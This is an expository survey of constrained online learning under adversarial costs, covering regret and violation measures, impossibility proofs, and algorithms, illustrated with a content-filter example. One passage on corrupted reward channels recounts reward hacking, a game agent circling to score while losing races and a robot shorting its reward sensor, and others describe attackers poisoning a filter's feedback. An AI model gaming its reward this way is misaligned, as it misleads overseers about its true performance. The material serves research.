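# Constraint satisfaction when an adversary chooses the costs

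## Decisions, costs and limits in repeated rounds

Constrained online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that deals with repeated decisions under limits the decision-maker sees only after acting. The decision-maker, or learner, is any algorithm that picks an action each round and updates on what it then sees. It tries to keep its losses small and stay within the limits. The adversary is whoever or whatever sets the losses and limits. It can be a market or a spell of bad weather as well as a saboteur, because the theory assumes nothing about how the losses and limits arise, and a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of them also covers malicious ones.

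The early problems came from engineering. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) describes a wireless transmitter that should deliver as many messages as possible while keeping its average power use below a threshold, without knowing in advance how much power the channel and the other users will demand. In *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2012), the limits are fixed and the learner knows them from the start, but it may exceed them in some rounds because satisfying them exactly every time takes too much computation. Newer models let the limits change arbitrarily from round to round. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) treats credit card fraud detection this way. The loss is high when the detector gives a legitimate payment a high fraud score, and the constraint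 requires a score close to 1 for every fraudulent payment.

### One round, and a filter as the example

In round t, the learner picks an action x_t from a known set. The adversary then sets a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t, each of which assigns a number to every action in the set. An action x is within the limit when g_t(x) is at most zero, and a positive value is the amount by which it exceeds the limit. The learner incurs the loss f_t(x_t) and the constraint value g_t(x_t), receives its feedback, and updates its strategy before the next round.

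*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) lets the adversary see x_t before it chooses the two functions, so nobody can expect the learner to obey the limit every time. The functions must be convex, meaning that their graphs are straight or curve upwards, and their slopes must stay below a known bound. Without that bound, a tiny change of action could cause an enormous change in cost.

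A crude example is a content filter whose permissiveness x ranges from 0, where it blocks everything, to 1, where it passes everything. A more permissive filter is more useful, so the loss is −x. In round t, the most permissive setting that lets no harm through is b_t, and the constraint function is x − b_t. The learner has to choose x_t before it knows b_t, which depends on what people send in that round. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses a problem of the same form (loss −x, constraint x − ½) to prove limits on what any learner can do.

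Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Setting x | Safe limit b | Loss −x | Constraint value x − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The learner chooses 0.7 in round 1, which turns out to be 0.2 too high, so it lowers its choice to 0.4 in round 2. A choice of 0.9 would have been fine in that round, so the learner goes up to 0.6 in round 3, which is again 0.2 too high. Its total loss over the three rounds is −1.7.

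How much the learner finds out after acting varies between models. With full feedback, it sees all of f_t and g_t, so it knows what every other action would have cost. With bandit feedback, it sees only the two values at the action it played. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler learns only what the machine they played paid out. For the filter, the two kinds of feedback can be equally informative, because a learner that knows the constraint has the form x − b_t can work out b_t from a single value. They differ again if the learner does not know the form of the constraint, or is told only whether some harm got through. Some models fall between the two, such as Aggarwal's, where the learner receives estimates of the constraint value and of both slopes at the action it played.

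### Regret, and the action to compare with

A total loss of −1.7 is usually judged against the total loss of a comparator, one fixed action chosen in hindsight and applied to all rounds. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the comparator's, on the losses that actually occurred. Researchers usually try to prove that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If regret grows like √T, then it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. As Mahdavi and colleagues put it for the classic problem, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed action in the long run.

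When there are limits, the definition of regret must specify which fixed actions may serve as the comparator. One option is to allow only always-safe actions, which satisfy the constraint in every round. In the three rounds above, these are the filter settings of at most 0.4, the lowest of the three limits, and the best of them has a total loss of −1.2. The learner's total loss is −1.7, so its regret is −1.7 + 1.2 = −0.5. The negative regret means the learner beat its comparator, but it did so by exceeding the limit twice, so a regret figure is almost useless without a violation figure.

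An average-safe action only has to satisfy the constraint on average over all rounds. The three limits average 0.6, so a filter fixed at 0.6 is average-safe. Its total loss is −1.8, and the learner's regret against it is +0.1, even though the learner's actions are the same as in the previous calculation.

The average-safe comparator is harder to match because every always-safe action is also average-safe. Mannor and colleagues used it and proved that in general no learner can match it while meeting the limit. According to Sarkar and Sinha, that result led later authors to use the always-safe comparator. The "K-benchmark" that Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) used in *Cautious regret minimization* falls between the two, since it must stay within budget over every window of K rounds. It is always-safe when K equals 1 and average-safe when K equals T.

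Using the always-safe comparator requires assuming that some action is safe in every round. The filter satisfies this assumption because a setting of 0 lets no harm through, but the comparator can still be weak. A single round with b_t = 0 among ten thousand mild ones forces the best always-safe setting down to 0, and every learner has a regret of zero or less against a filter that blocks everything. An adversary can therefore use one such round to make the guarantee empty without breaking it.

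### Three ways to count violation

Overshoots can be added up in different ways, and the choice decides whether caution in one round makes up for excess in another.

Terminal violation is the sum of all constraint values, or zero if that sum is negative, so early savings count in full against later excess. Hard violation is the sum of the positive constraint values only, with no credit for rounds under the limit. Budget violation is the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds, or zero if no run has a positive total. Savings within the run offset excess, but savings outside it, such as an early surplus, do not. Terminal violation is never larger than budget violation, which is never larger than hard violation. If no constraint value is negative, the three are equal.

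| Constraint values | Terminal | Budget | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1, +1, … over T rounds (T even) | 0 | 1 | T/2 |
| −1 for T/2 rounds, then +1 for T/2 rounds | 0 | T/2 | T/2 |
| The filter: +0.2, −0.5, +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The alternating sequence is Aggarwal's example. The learner's terminal violation is zero, but it breaks the limit in half of all rounds. Its hard violation therefore grows in proportion to T, the fastest growth possible when single overshoots are bounded. The second row has the same values in a different order, which leaves terminal violation unchanged but raises budget violation from 1 to T/2.

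Aggarwal interprets budget violation as the capacity of a battery. The battery starts full, drains with every overspend, and recharges with every saving, up to its capacity. The budget violation is the smallest capacity that never runs short. It equals the highest point of a running balance of the constraint values, which is reset to zero whenever it turns negative. For the filter, the balance goes 0.2, 0, 0.2, so the budget violation is 0.2.

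Electricity, advertising money and credit lines work like this, but harm mostly does not, because a stricter filter in round 2 cannot undo what got through in round 1. Hard violation is therefore the natural measure for safety limits, and the other two make the learner look better than it is. The abbreviation CCV, for cumulative constraint violation, has different meanings in different papers, so two theorems that bound it may guarantee very different things. Sinha and Vaze use it for hard violation when there is a loss to minimise, and for budget violation when there are only constraints. Aggarwal uses it for terminal violation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses it for the plain signed sum, which the paper calls weaker than the hard measure. (Slater's condition is the assumption that some action satisfies the limits with room to spare.)

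### Opponents that ignore, react or plan

An oblivious adversary chooses loss and constraint functions without regard to the learner's earlier actions. The functions can be as harmful as it likes, but it could have written them all out before the first round. A reactive adversary chooses them in response to what the learner has done. Most papers call this adversary "adaptive", including *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). In that paper, Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning once the adversary reacts, because the comparator's loss is computed on costs that were a response to the learner's own actions. Had the learner played the comparator's action all along, it would have faced different costs.

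Suppose that attackers take an interest in the filter only if its first setting is above 0.5. The limit is 0.5 in round 1. In every later round it is 0.2 if the attackers are interested and 0.9 if they are not. A learner starts at 0.7 and then stays at 0.2, for a total loss of −20.5 over 100 rounds. The best fixed setting that was safe in all the rounds that occurred is 0.2, with a loss of −20, so the learner's regret is −0.5, which looks excellent. But a filter fixed at 0.5 would not have attracted the attackers, would have stayed within every limit, and would have had a loss of −50. The learner's loss is 29.5 worse, and Arora and colleagues call this difference policy regret. It uses the loss the comparator would have had if the adversary had reacted to the comparator.

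A strategic opponent is a reactive adversary that has its own payoff and plans against the learner's update rule. A fraudster who wants to get a batch of messages through the filter on a particular day may send harmless ones for weeks beforehand, so that the learner sees high limits and drifts towards a permissive setting. The costs the learner sees in those weeks are all genuine. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) studies such an opponent, which it calls an "optimizer", in games where the opponent knows what type of algorithm it faces. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines how hard it is to compute the opponent's best plan. A strategic opponent behaves much more like a real spammer or fraudster than the worst-case adversary in the theorems does, because it hurts the learner only when doing so increases its own payoff.

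### True cost and reported cost

"The adversary chooses the costs" can mean that it sets the true cost, which is the harm an action does, or that it falsifies the reported cost, which is the figure the learner is given. In everything described so far, the adversary could only set the true cost. It could make a round as dangerous as it liked, but the learner then saw how dangerous the round had been.

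If the true limits are again 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, but someone alters the reports to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, a learner that stays at 0.7 sees constraint values of 0, −0.2 and 0 and has no reason to move. The true values are +0.2, −0.2 and +0.3, so the learner commits a hard violation of 0.5 over three rounds while its record shows none. False reports can also make a learner too cautious. If a campaign of bogus complaints pushes the filter down to 0 and holds it there for three rounds, it causes none of the harm that the constraint measures, but the learner has a regret of 1.2 against the always-safe setting of 0.4.

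Constraint reports are a sensitive target for falsification, for a reason Aggarwal explains when discussing noise. Adding a constant to the constraint changes which actions are permitted, whereas adding the same constant to every action's loss leaves regret unchanged, because the comparator's loss changes by the same amount. The noise Aggarwal studies is still a much milder defect than falsification, because its errors average out to zero and the errors in falsified reports may not.

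In AI safety, the distinction goes back at least to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which separates true from observed reward (a reward is a loss with the sign reversed) and counts regret only in true reward. One of its examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another, a hypothetical one, is a household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. Neither example involves an attacker, but a bad sensor or a badly written scoring rule can make observed reward differ from true reward just as an attacker can.

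Recent work treats the false report as an adversary's move. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026), the learner adjusts the width of its range of answers using one bit per round that indicates whether the range missed the truth. The adversary may flip that bit, and the number of flips measures the corruption. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) let the adversary both choose the true rewards and corrupt the feedback. The adversary sets the rewards based on the history so far while the learner draws its action at random. After seeing that action and the uncorrupted reading, the adversary adds a false amount, within a total budget C for all rounds, and the learner sees only the sum. Di and Gu give click fraud and fake ratings as examples.

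Di and Gu give two reasons why an adversary who already sets the true rewards can still gain by lying about them. First, the lie can depend on which action the learner drew, while the true rewards in their protocol cannot. Second, regret is still measured on the true rewards, so a learner that does well on the reported rewards may be doing badly on the true ones. A proof that covers every possible sequence of true costs can therefore fail when the reports are false. It matters, then, whether each guarantee holds against an adversary who sets the true costs, one who misreports them, or both, and whether it still holds when the adversary reacts or plans.

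## Proof that limits on the average can cost the learner its reward

Mannor and colleagues proved that when an adversary chooses the costs, a learner cannot in general match the reward of the best action that meets the limit on average. This holds even if the learner sees every true cost and has to meet the limit only on average. Their proof uses a game small enough to work through by hand, and much of the later theory consists of ways to avoid this result.

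### A game with two actions on each side

In each round the learner chooses to go or to hold, and at the same moment the opponent makes the round mild or harsh.

| | Mild round | Harsh round |
|---|---|---|
| Go | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Hold | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The penalty is the constraint value, and its long-run average may not exceed 0. Going always earns more than holding. However, going in a harsh round uses a unit of budget, while every other combination of action and round saves one.

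Let q be the share of harsh rounds, and suppose the learner goes with probability α in every round. The penalty is +1 when the learner goes in a harsh round and −1 otherwise. The learner goes in a harsh round in a share αq of all rounds, so the average penalty is 2αq − 1. Going earns 1 in every round, while holding loses 1 in harsh rounds and earns 0 in the others, so the average reward is α − (1 − α)q.

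Both averages rise with α, so the best mix uses the largest α the limit permits. If q is at most 1/2, the learner can go every time and earn 1. If q is larger, α can be at most 1/(2q), and the reward is 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q. This reward is about 0.42 when three quarters of the rounds are harsh and 0 when all are. Mannor and colleagues call this function of q the reward-in-hindsight. A learner that knew q in advance could earn it with a fixed mix.

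### The opponent's switching strategy

To keep the learner from earning it without that knowledge, the opponent only has to track how often the learner has gone since the start. It then repeats two steps:

1. Make the rounds harsh, for at least one round, until the learner's overall share of going is 3/4 or less.
2. Make the rounds mild, for as many rounds as step 1 lasted. Then return to step 1.

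If a learner's share stays above 3/4, the harsh rounds continue forever and its average penalty settles above 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2, which breaks the limit. A learner that meets the limit must therefore end step 1 every time, so the cycle repeats forever.

Whenever step 2 ends, exactly half of all rounds so far have been harsh, so the reward-in-hindsight is 1. When the mild stretch began, the learner had gone in at most 3/4 of the rounds. The mild stretch was no longer than everything before it, so even if the learner went in every round of it, its overall share is at most 7/8, halfway between 3/4 and 1. Holding never earns more than 0, so the average reward is also at most 7/8. The shortfall at the end of every cycle is therefore at least 1/8 per round, which makes the regret at least T/8.

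Suppose the learner goes for 300 harsh rounds, then holds for 100 to stop the overspending. Its share is now exactly 3/4. Then 400 mild rounds follow, and it goes in all of them. Its total reward is 300 − 100 + 400 = 600, or 0.75 per round, and it finishes with 200 units of budget unspent. Going in all 800 rounds would have earned 800 with an average penalty of exactly 0. Holding for those 100 rounds was a mistake only because the harsh rounds ended. If they had continued, a learner that kept going would have moved further and further over the limit.

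The game depends on the opponent being able to influence how much of the budget an action uses. Mannor and colleagues show that if the penalty depends only on the learner's action, or only on the opponent's, the learner can attain the reward-in-hindsight, provided it can always meet the limit. An adversary that controls only the rewards does much less harm. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the constraints come from a fixed random source and some strategy meets the limits with room to spare, a learner can keep both regret and terminal violation at order √T.

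### What the learner can still secure

The reward-in-hindsight stays at 1 until q = 1/2, then falls to 0 at q = 1. Its closed convex hull is the highest curve that never rises above it and never bends downwards, which here is the straight line 1 − q between the two ends. Mannor and colleagues prove that the learner can attain the hull while meeting the limit. When half the rounds are harsh, this guarantees a reward of 1/2, compared with 1 in hindsight.

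The proof uses approachability, a theory David Blackwell published in 1956, which treats several running averages as the coordinates of one moving point. Suppose the target region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the learner has a response to every mix of the opponent's actions that puts the expected point inside the region, it can steer the moving point into the region whatever the opponent does. In this game the coordinates are the average reward, the average penalty and the share of harsh rounds, and the target region contains the points where the average penalty is at most 0 and the average reward is at least 1 − q.

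The reward-in-hindsight cannot replace 1 − q here, because the region would no longer be convex. It would contain a reward of 1 with no harsh rounds and a reward of 0 with only harsh rounds, but not their midpoint, a reward of 1/2 with half the rounds harsh. The switching opponent moves the averages back and forth between those two points.

Blackwell's theory shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it. Mannor and colleagues therefore describe another strategy, in which the learner forecasts the chance of a harsh round and plays the best mix for that forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the rounds with a forecast of 30% turn out harsh. Even with perfect forecasts, the learner can fall short of the reward-in-hindsight. If it foresees a harsh half followed by a mild half, it meets the limit separately in each, earns 0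 in the first and 1 in the second, and averages 1/2. To average 1, it would have to exceed the limit in the harsh half and rely on the mild half to bring the overall average back within the limit.

The authors knew of no efficient way to produce calibrated forecasts, so their experiment used two methods that needed less computation. The task was to decide when to put a computer's processor to sleep, with a limit on how often the user would notice a delay. On a 90-minute recording with more than 500,000 interrupts, a forecaster that gave recent interrupts more weight saved more power than a standard weighting method at the same average delay. Nobody in that recording was trying to cause delays, so the result does not show how well either method would work against an adversary.

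With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more than the hull. To prove this, Mannor and colleagues let the opponent play in long blocks, starting with those where allowing more penalty would increase the reward most. In the game above, the harsh block comes first, because each extra unit of penalty there adds a unit of reward. A larger allowance adds nothing in the mild block, where the learner can already go every time, so there is no reason to save any for it. The learner would earn more by exceeding the limit in the harsh block and making up for it in the mild one, but it must also be within the limit when the harsh block ends. The best it can do is go half the time in the harsh block and always in the mild one, for an average reward of 1/2. The learner in the numerical example earned 0.75 only because it was 200 units over the limit at round 400.

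This proof ranks the blocks by the value of extra budget, but with several constraints there may be no single ranking. Mannor and colleagues left open whether the hull is still the best possible in that case. They also left a gap between the rate at which the general theory brings the learner's average to its target, about t^(−1/3), and the best conceivable rate, t^(−1/2).

### Comparators that balance the budget in every window

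Later work kept the adversarial limits but compared the learner with a weaker benchmark. Liakopoulos and colleagues use a K-benchmark, which must stay within budget over every window of K rounds. Square-root guarantees exist for K = 1, where the benchmark must stay within budget in every round.

Their algorithm keeps a tally of overspending, much like the running balance used to measure budget violation. Each round, it shifts the action to reduce the sum of V times the loss and the tally times the constraint value, where V is a fixed number. A small V makes the learner cautious. For any V from K up to T, regret is of order KT/V + √T and terminal violation is of order √(VT).

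Ignoring constants, suppose there are T = 1,000,000 rounds and each window has K = 100 rounds. With V = 10,000, regret is about 11,000, or 0.011 per round, and violation is about 100,000, or 0.1 per round. Raising V to 100,000 cuts regret to about 2,000 but more than triples the violation. Both quantities are sublinear only if V grows faster than K and more slowly than T, so the method works for every window length that grows more slowly than T, but the impossibility result applies again when K = T.

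The losses and constraints must be convex with bounded slopes, and some fixed action must stay within the budget over every window. That action needs no safety margin. This matters when the constraint counts failures and the limit is zero, because a count is never negative and so no action can be strictly below the limit.

How useful the guarantee is depends on how long the harsh periods last. In the go-or-hold game, if harsh and mild rounds alternate, going every time balances the budget over any two consecutive rounds, so with K = 2 the comparator earns the full 1. If the first half is harsh and the second half mild, any window shorter than T/2 can fall entirely within the harsh half. The comparator may then go only half the time, and its average reward over the run is 1/4, less than the 1/2 that the convex hull guarantees. The theorem still holds when an adversary can make harsh periods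 longer than K, but it loses most of its value.

A longer window does not always set a stricter standard. Liakopoulos and colleagues give the example of an advertiser with a budget of 30 for three rounds, in which the price multipliers are 10, 0 and 8. The highest constant bid that fits the budget is 1 for windows of one round, 2 for windows of two, and 5/3 for windows of three. In their simulations, though, longer windows tended to make the comparator harder to match.

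### A fixed fraction of the best reward

Castiglioni and colleagues keep the average-safe comparator but guarantee the learner only part of its reward. They assume that some strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, satisfies every limit in every round by a margin of at least ρ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and constraint values between −1 and 1. The learner then earns at least a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best average-safe reward, minus a term of order √T/ρ. Its terminal violation is also of order √T/ρ. The fraction is one fifth when ρ is 0.25 and one half when ρ is 1, the largest possible margin.

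The fraction comes from a mixture of two strategies. With ρ = 0.25, the mixture plays the strictly safe strategy with probability 0.8 and the best average-safe strategy with probability 0.2. In any round, the first contributes at most 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.2 to the expected constraint value and the second at most 0.2 × 1 = +0.2, so the mixture never exceeds the limit in expectation. It earns at least a fifth of the best reward because no reward is negative. The learner is in effect measured against this always-safe mixture, which is a much easier benchmark than the average-safe strategy itself.

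The algorithm has two phases. In the first, one learning routine picks actions while another sets a penalty for violating each limit. If the accumulated violation approaches the most that the remaining rounds could offset, the algorithm enters the second phase, recovery, and ignores reward. An advertiser with a budget would then bid close to nothing for the rest of the campaign.

The algorithm needs a lower bound on ρ before it starts so that it can set the switching point. It cannot estimate this bound from early rounds, because an adversary can leave a wide margin at first and narrow it later. When the constraints come from a fixed random source, about √T trial rounds are enough to find a lower bound, and the same algorithm then competes with the full best reward. The adversary in the theorem may react to the learner's earlier decisions, but the comparator's reward is still computed on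 the functions that actually occurred.

In the go-or-hold game the margin is 1, since holding always has a penalty of −1. The guarantee is therefore half the best reward, after rewards are rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. For a harsh half followed by a mild half, this is 0 on the original scale, again less than the hull's 1/2. However, the method of Castiglioni and colleagues handles several constraints, bandit feedback and non-convex functions, and is built from standard learning routines.

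### Budgets that run out

In the "bandits with knapsacks" problem, each action (or "arm") earns a reward and uses up some of a resource that never refills. The run ends when the resource is exhausted, so the learner cannot overspend, and only its total reward matters.

Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, use a two-arm example to show why an adversary makes this hard. The learner has 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500. The first arm uses none of the budget and earns nothing. Each pull of the second arm uses 1 unit of the budget and earns 1/2 during the first 500 rounds. In the remaining rounds, the second arm earns either always 0 or always 1, and the learner can't tell which from the first half.

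If the later rounds are worthless, the best fixed plan is to use the second arm until the budget is gone, for a reward of 250. If they are valuable, the best fixed plan is to use that arm with probability 1/2 throughout, for a reward of 375. The table compares three ways of dividing the budget and gives each one's competitive ratio, which is the best fixed plan's reward divided by the learner's.

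| Spent in first half | Reward if arm later earns 0 | Ratio | Reward if arm later earns 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 2 | 375 | 1 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1.5 |

Spending 400 is the best compromise, and no learner can get below 5/4 in both cases. This holds even against an oblivious adversary. The switching opponent in the go-or-hold game watches the learner, but the learner's basic difficulty is having to spend or save before it knows what comes next, which it faces whether or not it is watched.

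Immorlica and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same idea to force the ratio up to order log T, and they give an algorithm that achieves this order. They compare the learner with the best fixed set of probabilities over arms. If the comparator could switch arms between rounds, the ratio would be at least T/B² in some problems with a budget of B. If it had to use one arm throughout, the ratio could be as large as the number of arms, and picking one arm at random and keeping it would do about as well as any other strategy. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) also considers the best fixed distribution the right benchmark, and explains that the problem is difficult because the learner has to do well on every initial stretch of the run without knowing which stretch will matter.

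When the budget is a constant share ρ of the number of rounds, a learner can avoid the logarithmic factor and secure a fraction ρ of the best reward. Castiglioni and colleagues recover this result from their own theorem. For example, an advertiser who can afford half the auctions is guaranteed about half the best reward, however long the campaign.

A spending plan can remove the loss of a constant factor. Advertising platforms such as Meta and Google predict how traffic will vary and divide an advertiser's budget over the day accordingly. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) gives the learner such a plan and requires the comparator's expected spending to stay within it in every round. The learner may depart from the plan as long as it stays within the total budget. Regret is then of order √T/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the smallest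 amount the plan allots to any round. If the plan leaves some rounds with almost nothing, this bound becomes useless, but a modified algorithm achieves regret of order T^(3/4).

In the two-arm example, an even plan allots 0.5 to each round. The comparator then uses the second arm half the time and earns 125 or 375, depending on the second half, and a learner that spends evenly matches it in both cases. But if the later rounds are worthless, the best plan without the restriction would have earned 250. Regret disappears because the comparator may no longer spend everything early, so the value of the guarantee depends on the plan. The theorem also assumes that the plan is given and that some action costs and earns nothing.

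Other work lets the comparator follow a plan less closely. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) allows strategies that spend at a nearly steady pace. When the pace must hold within windows of w rounds, regret is of order T/√w + √(wT), and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this. The bound is smallest, at order T^(3/4), when w is about √T. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) allows strategies that change from round to round, as long as their total spending to date always stays close enough to the plan's.

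### Limits that drift only a little

All of these guarantees hold the learner to a lower standard even if the adversary barely interferes. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) object to this, particularly in the fractional guarantees, where a slight disturbance of the constraints reduces the guaranteed reward from the best reward to a fraction of it. Their own bounds worsen gradually as C, a measure of drift, increases.

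Each constraint has a true average value for each action in each round. For one constraint, C is the total distance, over all rounds and actions, between these values and the fixed list of values, one per action, that is closest to them over the whole run. With several constraints, C is the largest of these totals. It is 0 when the constraint values come from one fixed random source, however noisy, and it can be as large as order T. The paper calls C "corruption", although it measures changes in the true limits, and the learner's readings of them are genuine.

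With full feedback, both hard violation and regret against the average-safe comparator are of order √T + C, apart from logarithms and a factor of 1/ρ on C in the regret bound. The learner does not need to know C. In a go-or-hold game of a million rounds, 500 of them harsh and the rest mild, C is 1,000 because each harsh round moves the penalty for going by 2. The two terms add up to about 2,000, or 0.002 per round. If half the rounds are harsh, C equals T and the bound is too large to be useful. C does not depend on the order of the rounds, so this is true even when harsh and mild rounds strictly alternate, a pattern that a two-round window handles perfectly.

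The algorithm averages the constraint values it has seen for each action and restricts itself to mixes of actions that look safe, with some allowance for random error. Drift can make the best mix look unsafe for a while. But if some mix is safe by a margin ρ in every round, as the theorem assumes, the algorithm can always play a blend of that mix and the best one. In round t, the best mix can have weight ρ/(ρ + 2C/t) in the blend. With ρ = 0.25 and C = 100, this weight is one half in round 800 and 99% in round 80,000. The ρ/(1+ρ) guarantee uses the same blend, except that here the weight on the best mix grows with t.

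Hard violation is a stronger measure than the terminal violation in the other theorems, but Stradi and colleagues apply it to the learner's probabilities, not to the actions it draws. A learner that picks with equal probability between an action with a constraint value of +1 and one with −1 has an expected value of 0, so its violation counts as zero even though about half of its actions break the limit. They chose this definition because otherwise even the best mix of actions that is safe on average would show violation in proportion to T. The bound is therefore much less reassuring than the word "hard" suggests for a safety limit that must hold each time.

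Bandit feedback on the losses alone does not change the rates. If the learner also sees the constraint value only for the action it played, hard violation is still of order √T + C, but regret rises to √T + C√T. The averages for rarely played actions no longer improve on their own, so the algorithm must first try every action about √T times. The result also requires a single action that is safe in every round, not just a safe mix of actions. With C = 1,000 and a million rounds, C√T is a million, so the regret bound is vacuous. Trying each action about T^(3/4) times instead lowers the regret bound to about 63,000 in this example, again ignoring constants, but raises the violation bound to about 33,000.

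No one knows whether the extra factor of √T is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that bandit feedback forces higher regret, so that when C is about √T, any learner that keeps hard violation at order √T would have regret larger than √T by some power of T. They have no proof because the hard cases would have to combine random and adversarial behaviour, and standard lower-bound techniques handle only one of the two.

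## Algorithms with proved guarantees when one action is always safe

No learner can reliably match a comparator that exceeds the limit in some rounds and makes up for it in others. The impossibility proof no longer applies if the comparator must be safe in every round. Several fairly simple algorithms then keep both regret and hard violation sublinear for every sequence of convex losses and limits, including sequences that an adversary chooses in reaction to the learner. These guarantees require that some action turns out to have been safe in every round, but the learner does not need to know which one.

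### Why the assumption helps, and what it excludes

In the go-or-hold game, the learner's caution in harsh rounds became a mistake once enough mild rounds followed. An always-safe comparator can't go more often in mild rounds, because it must go the same share of the time in every round, and any share above half would exceed the limit in a harsh round. When half the rounds are harsh, it earns at most 1/4 per round: it gains 1/2 from going and loses 1/4 from holding in harsh rounds. The average-safe comparator can go every time and earns 1 per round. A learner that goes half the time from the start matches the always-safe comparator.

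Each round can only remove actions from the set of possible comparators. If a filter setting of 0.7 turns out to be unsafe in round 10, it cannot be an always-safe setting whatever happens later, so the learner loses nothing by avoiding it from then on.

The assumption also restricts the adversary, which can choose each limit freely but must leave at least one action that satisfies all of them. Suppose an attack in one round requires a filter setting of at most 0.4, and in another round emergency messages get through only at 0.6 or above. No setting satisfies both limits, so there is no comparator and the theorems do not apply, however the algorithm chooses its settings.

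Some guarantees hold without a common safe action, but they are weaker. Sinha and Vaze study a learner that has limits but no losses. If some action meets the limits in total over every run of S consecutive rounds, their method keeps budget violation over T rounds at order √(ST). Otherwise, budget violation is at most of order P^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, where P measures how badly the best fixed action violates the limits. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10,000 for S = 100 and about 100,000 for P = 1,000. Supantha and Sinha (2025) also do not assume a common safe action in *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*. Their problems include losses as well as limits, and they compare the learner with a sequence of actions that may change over time.

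The best always-safe action can be a low standard for measuring regret. If the filter's limit is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the best always-safe setting is 0.2, although 0.5 is safe on average. For limits drawn from a fixed distribution, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* uses a comparator that is safe in expectation. Its algorithm has expected regret of order √T against that comparator, and the expected signed sum of its constraint values is of order √T·log T.

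### Earlier rates

Mahdavi and colleagues started with limits that are fixed and known. Their first algorithm had regret of order √T and exceeded the limits by a total of order T^(3/4). They could remove this excess by giving the algorithm slightly stricter limits, which it could exceed by a small amount while still meeting the real ones in total. This raised regret to order T^(3/4).

Neely and Yu (2017) let the constraints change arbitrarily and proved bounds of order √T on both regret and violation. They had to assume that some action satisfies every constraint with a margin of η, and their bounds grow as η shrinks. Sinha and Vaze point out that this assumption excludes constraint functions that are never negative, such as the max(0, g) that usually replaces g when hard violation is measured.

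Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022) removed the margin and bounded hard violation, but only at order T^(3/4). Their algorithm also has to solve a full optimisation problem in every round.

### A penalty that grows exponentially

Sinha and Vaze reduced the hard violation to order √T·log T with a method that needs only one gradient step per round. The method adds the constraint to the loss as a penalty whose weight grows exponentially with the violation so far.

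Let D be the largest distance between two actions and G the steepest slope of any loss or constraint. The method divides all functions by 2GD, so that the losses of any two actions differ by at most 1/2 in a round. It also treats negative constraint values as zero, which the notation [g]+ indicates. Below, f_t and g_t stand for the rescaled functions. After each round the learner computes the following:

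- the running violation, Q_t = Q_{t−1} + [g_t(x_t)]+, starting from Q_0 = 0
- the price of further violation, Φ'(Q_t) = λe^(λQ_t), which is the slope of Φ(Q) = e^(λQ) − 1, with λ = 1/(2√T)
- the combined cost, F_t(x) = f_t(x) + Φ'(Q_t)·[g_t(x)]+

It then moves from x_t in the direction that lowers F_t fastest, and if the step leaves the action set, it returns to the nearest point in the set. The steps get shorter as the sum of the squared slopes of past combined costs grows.

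The proof compares the rise in Φ with the penalty. Because Φ curves upwards, its rise in one round is at most its slope at the end of the round times the change in Q:

Φ(Q_t) − Φ(Q_{t−1}) ≤ Φ'(Q_t)·[g_t(x_t)]+

Now take any always-safe action x*. Its penalty is zero in every round, so F_t(x*) = f_t(x*). Adding f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*) to both sides turns the right-hand side into F_t(x_t) − F_t(x*), and summing over all rounds gives

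Φ(Q_T) + regret ≤ regret on the combined costs.

This step depends on the comparator being safe in every round. Such an action incurs no penalty, however the penalty weight changes between rounds. An action that is safe only on average could exceed the limit in rounds when the weight is high.

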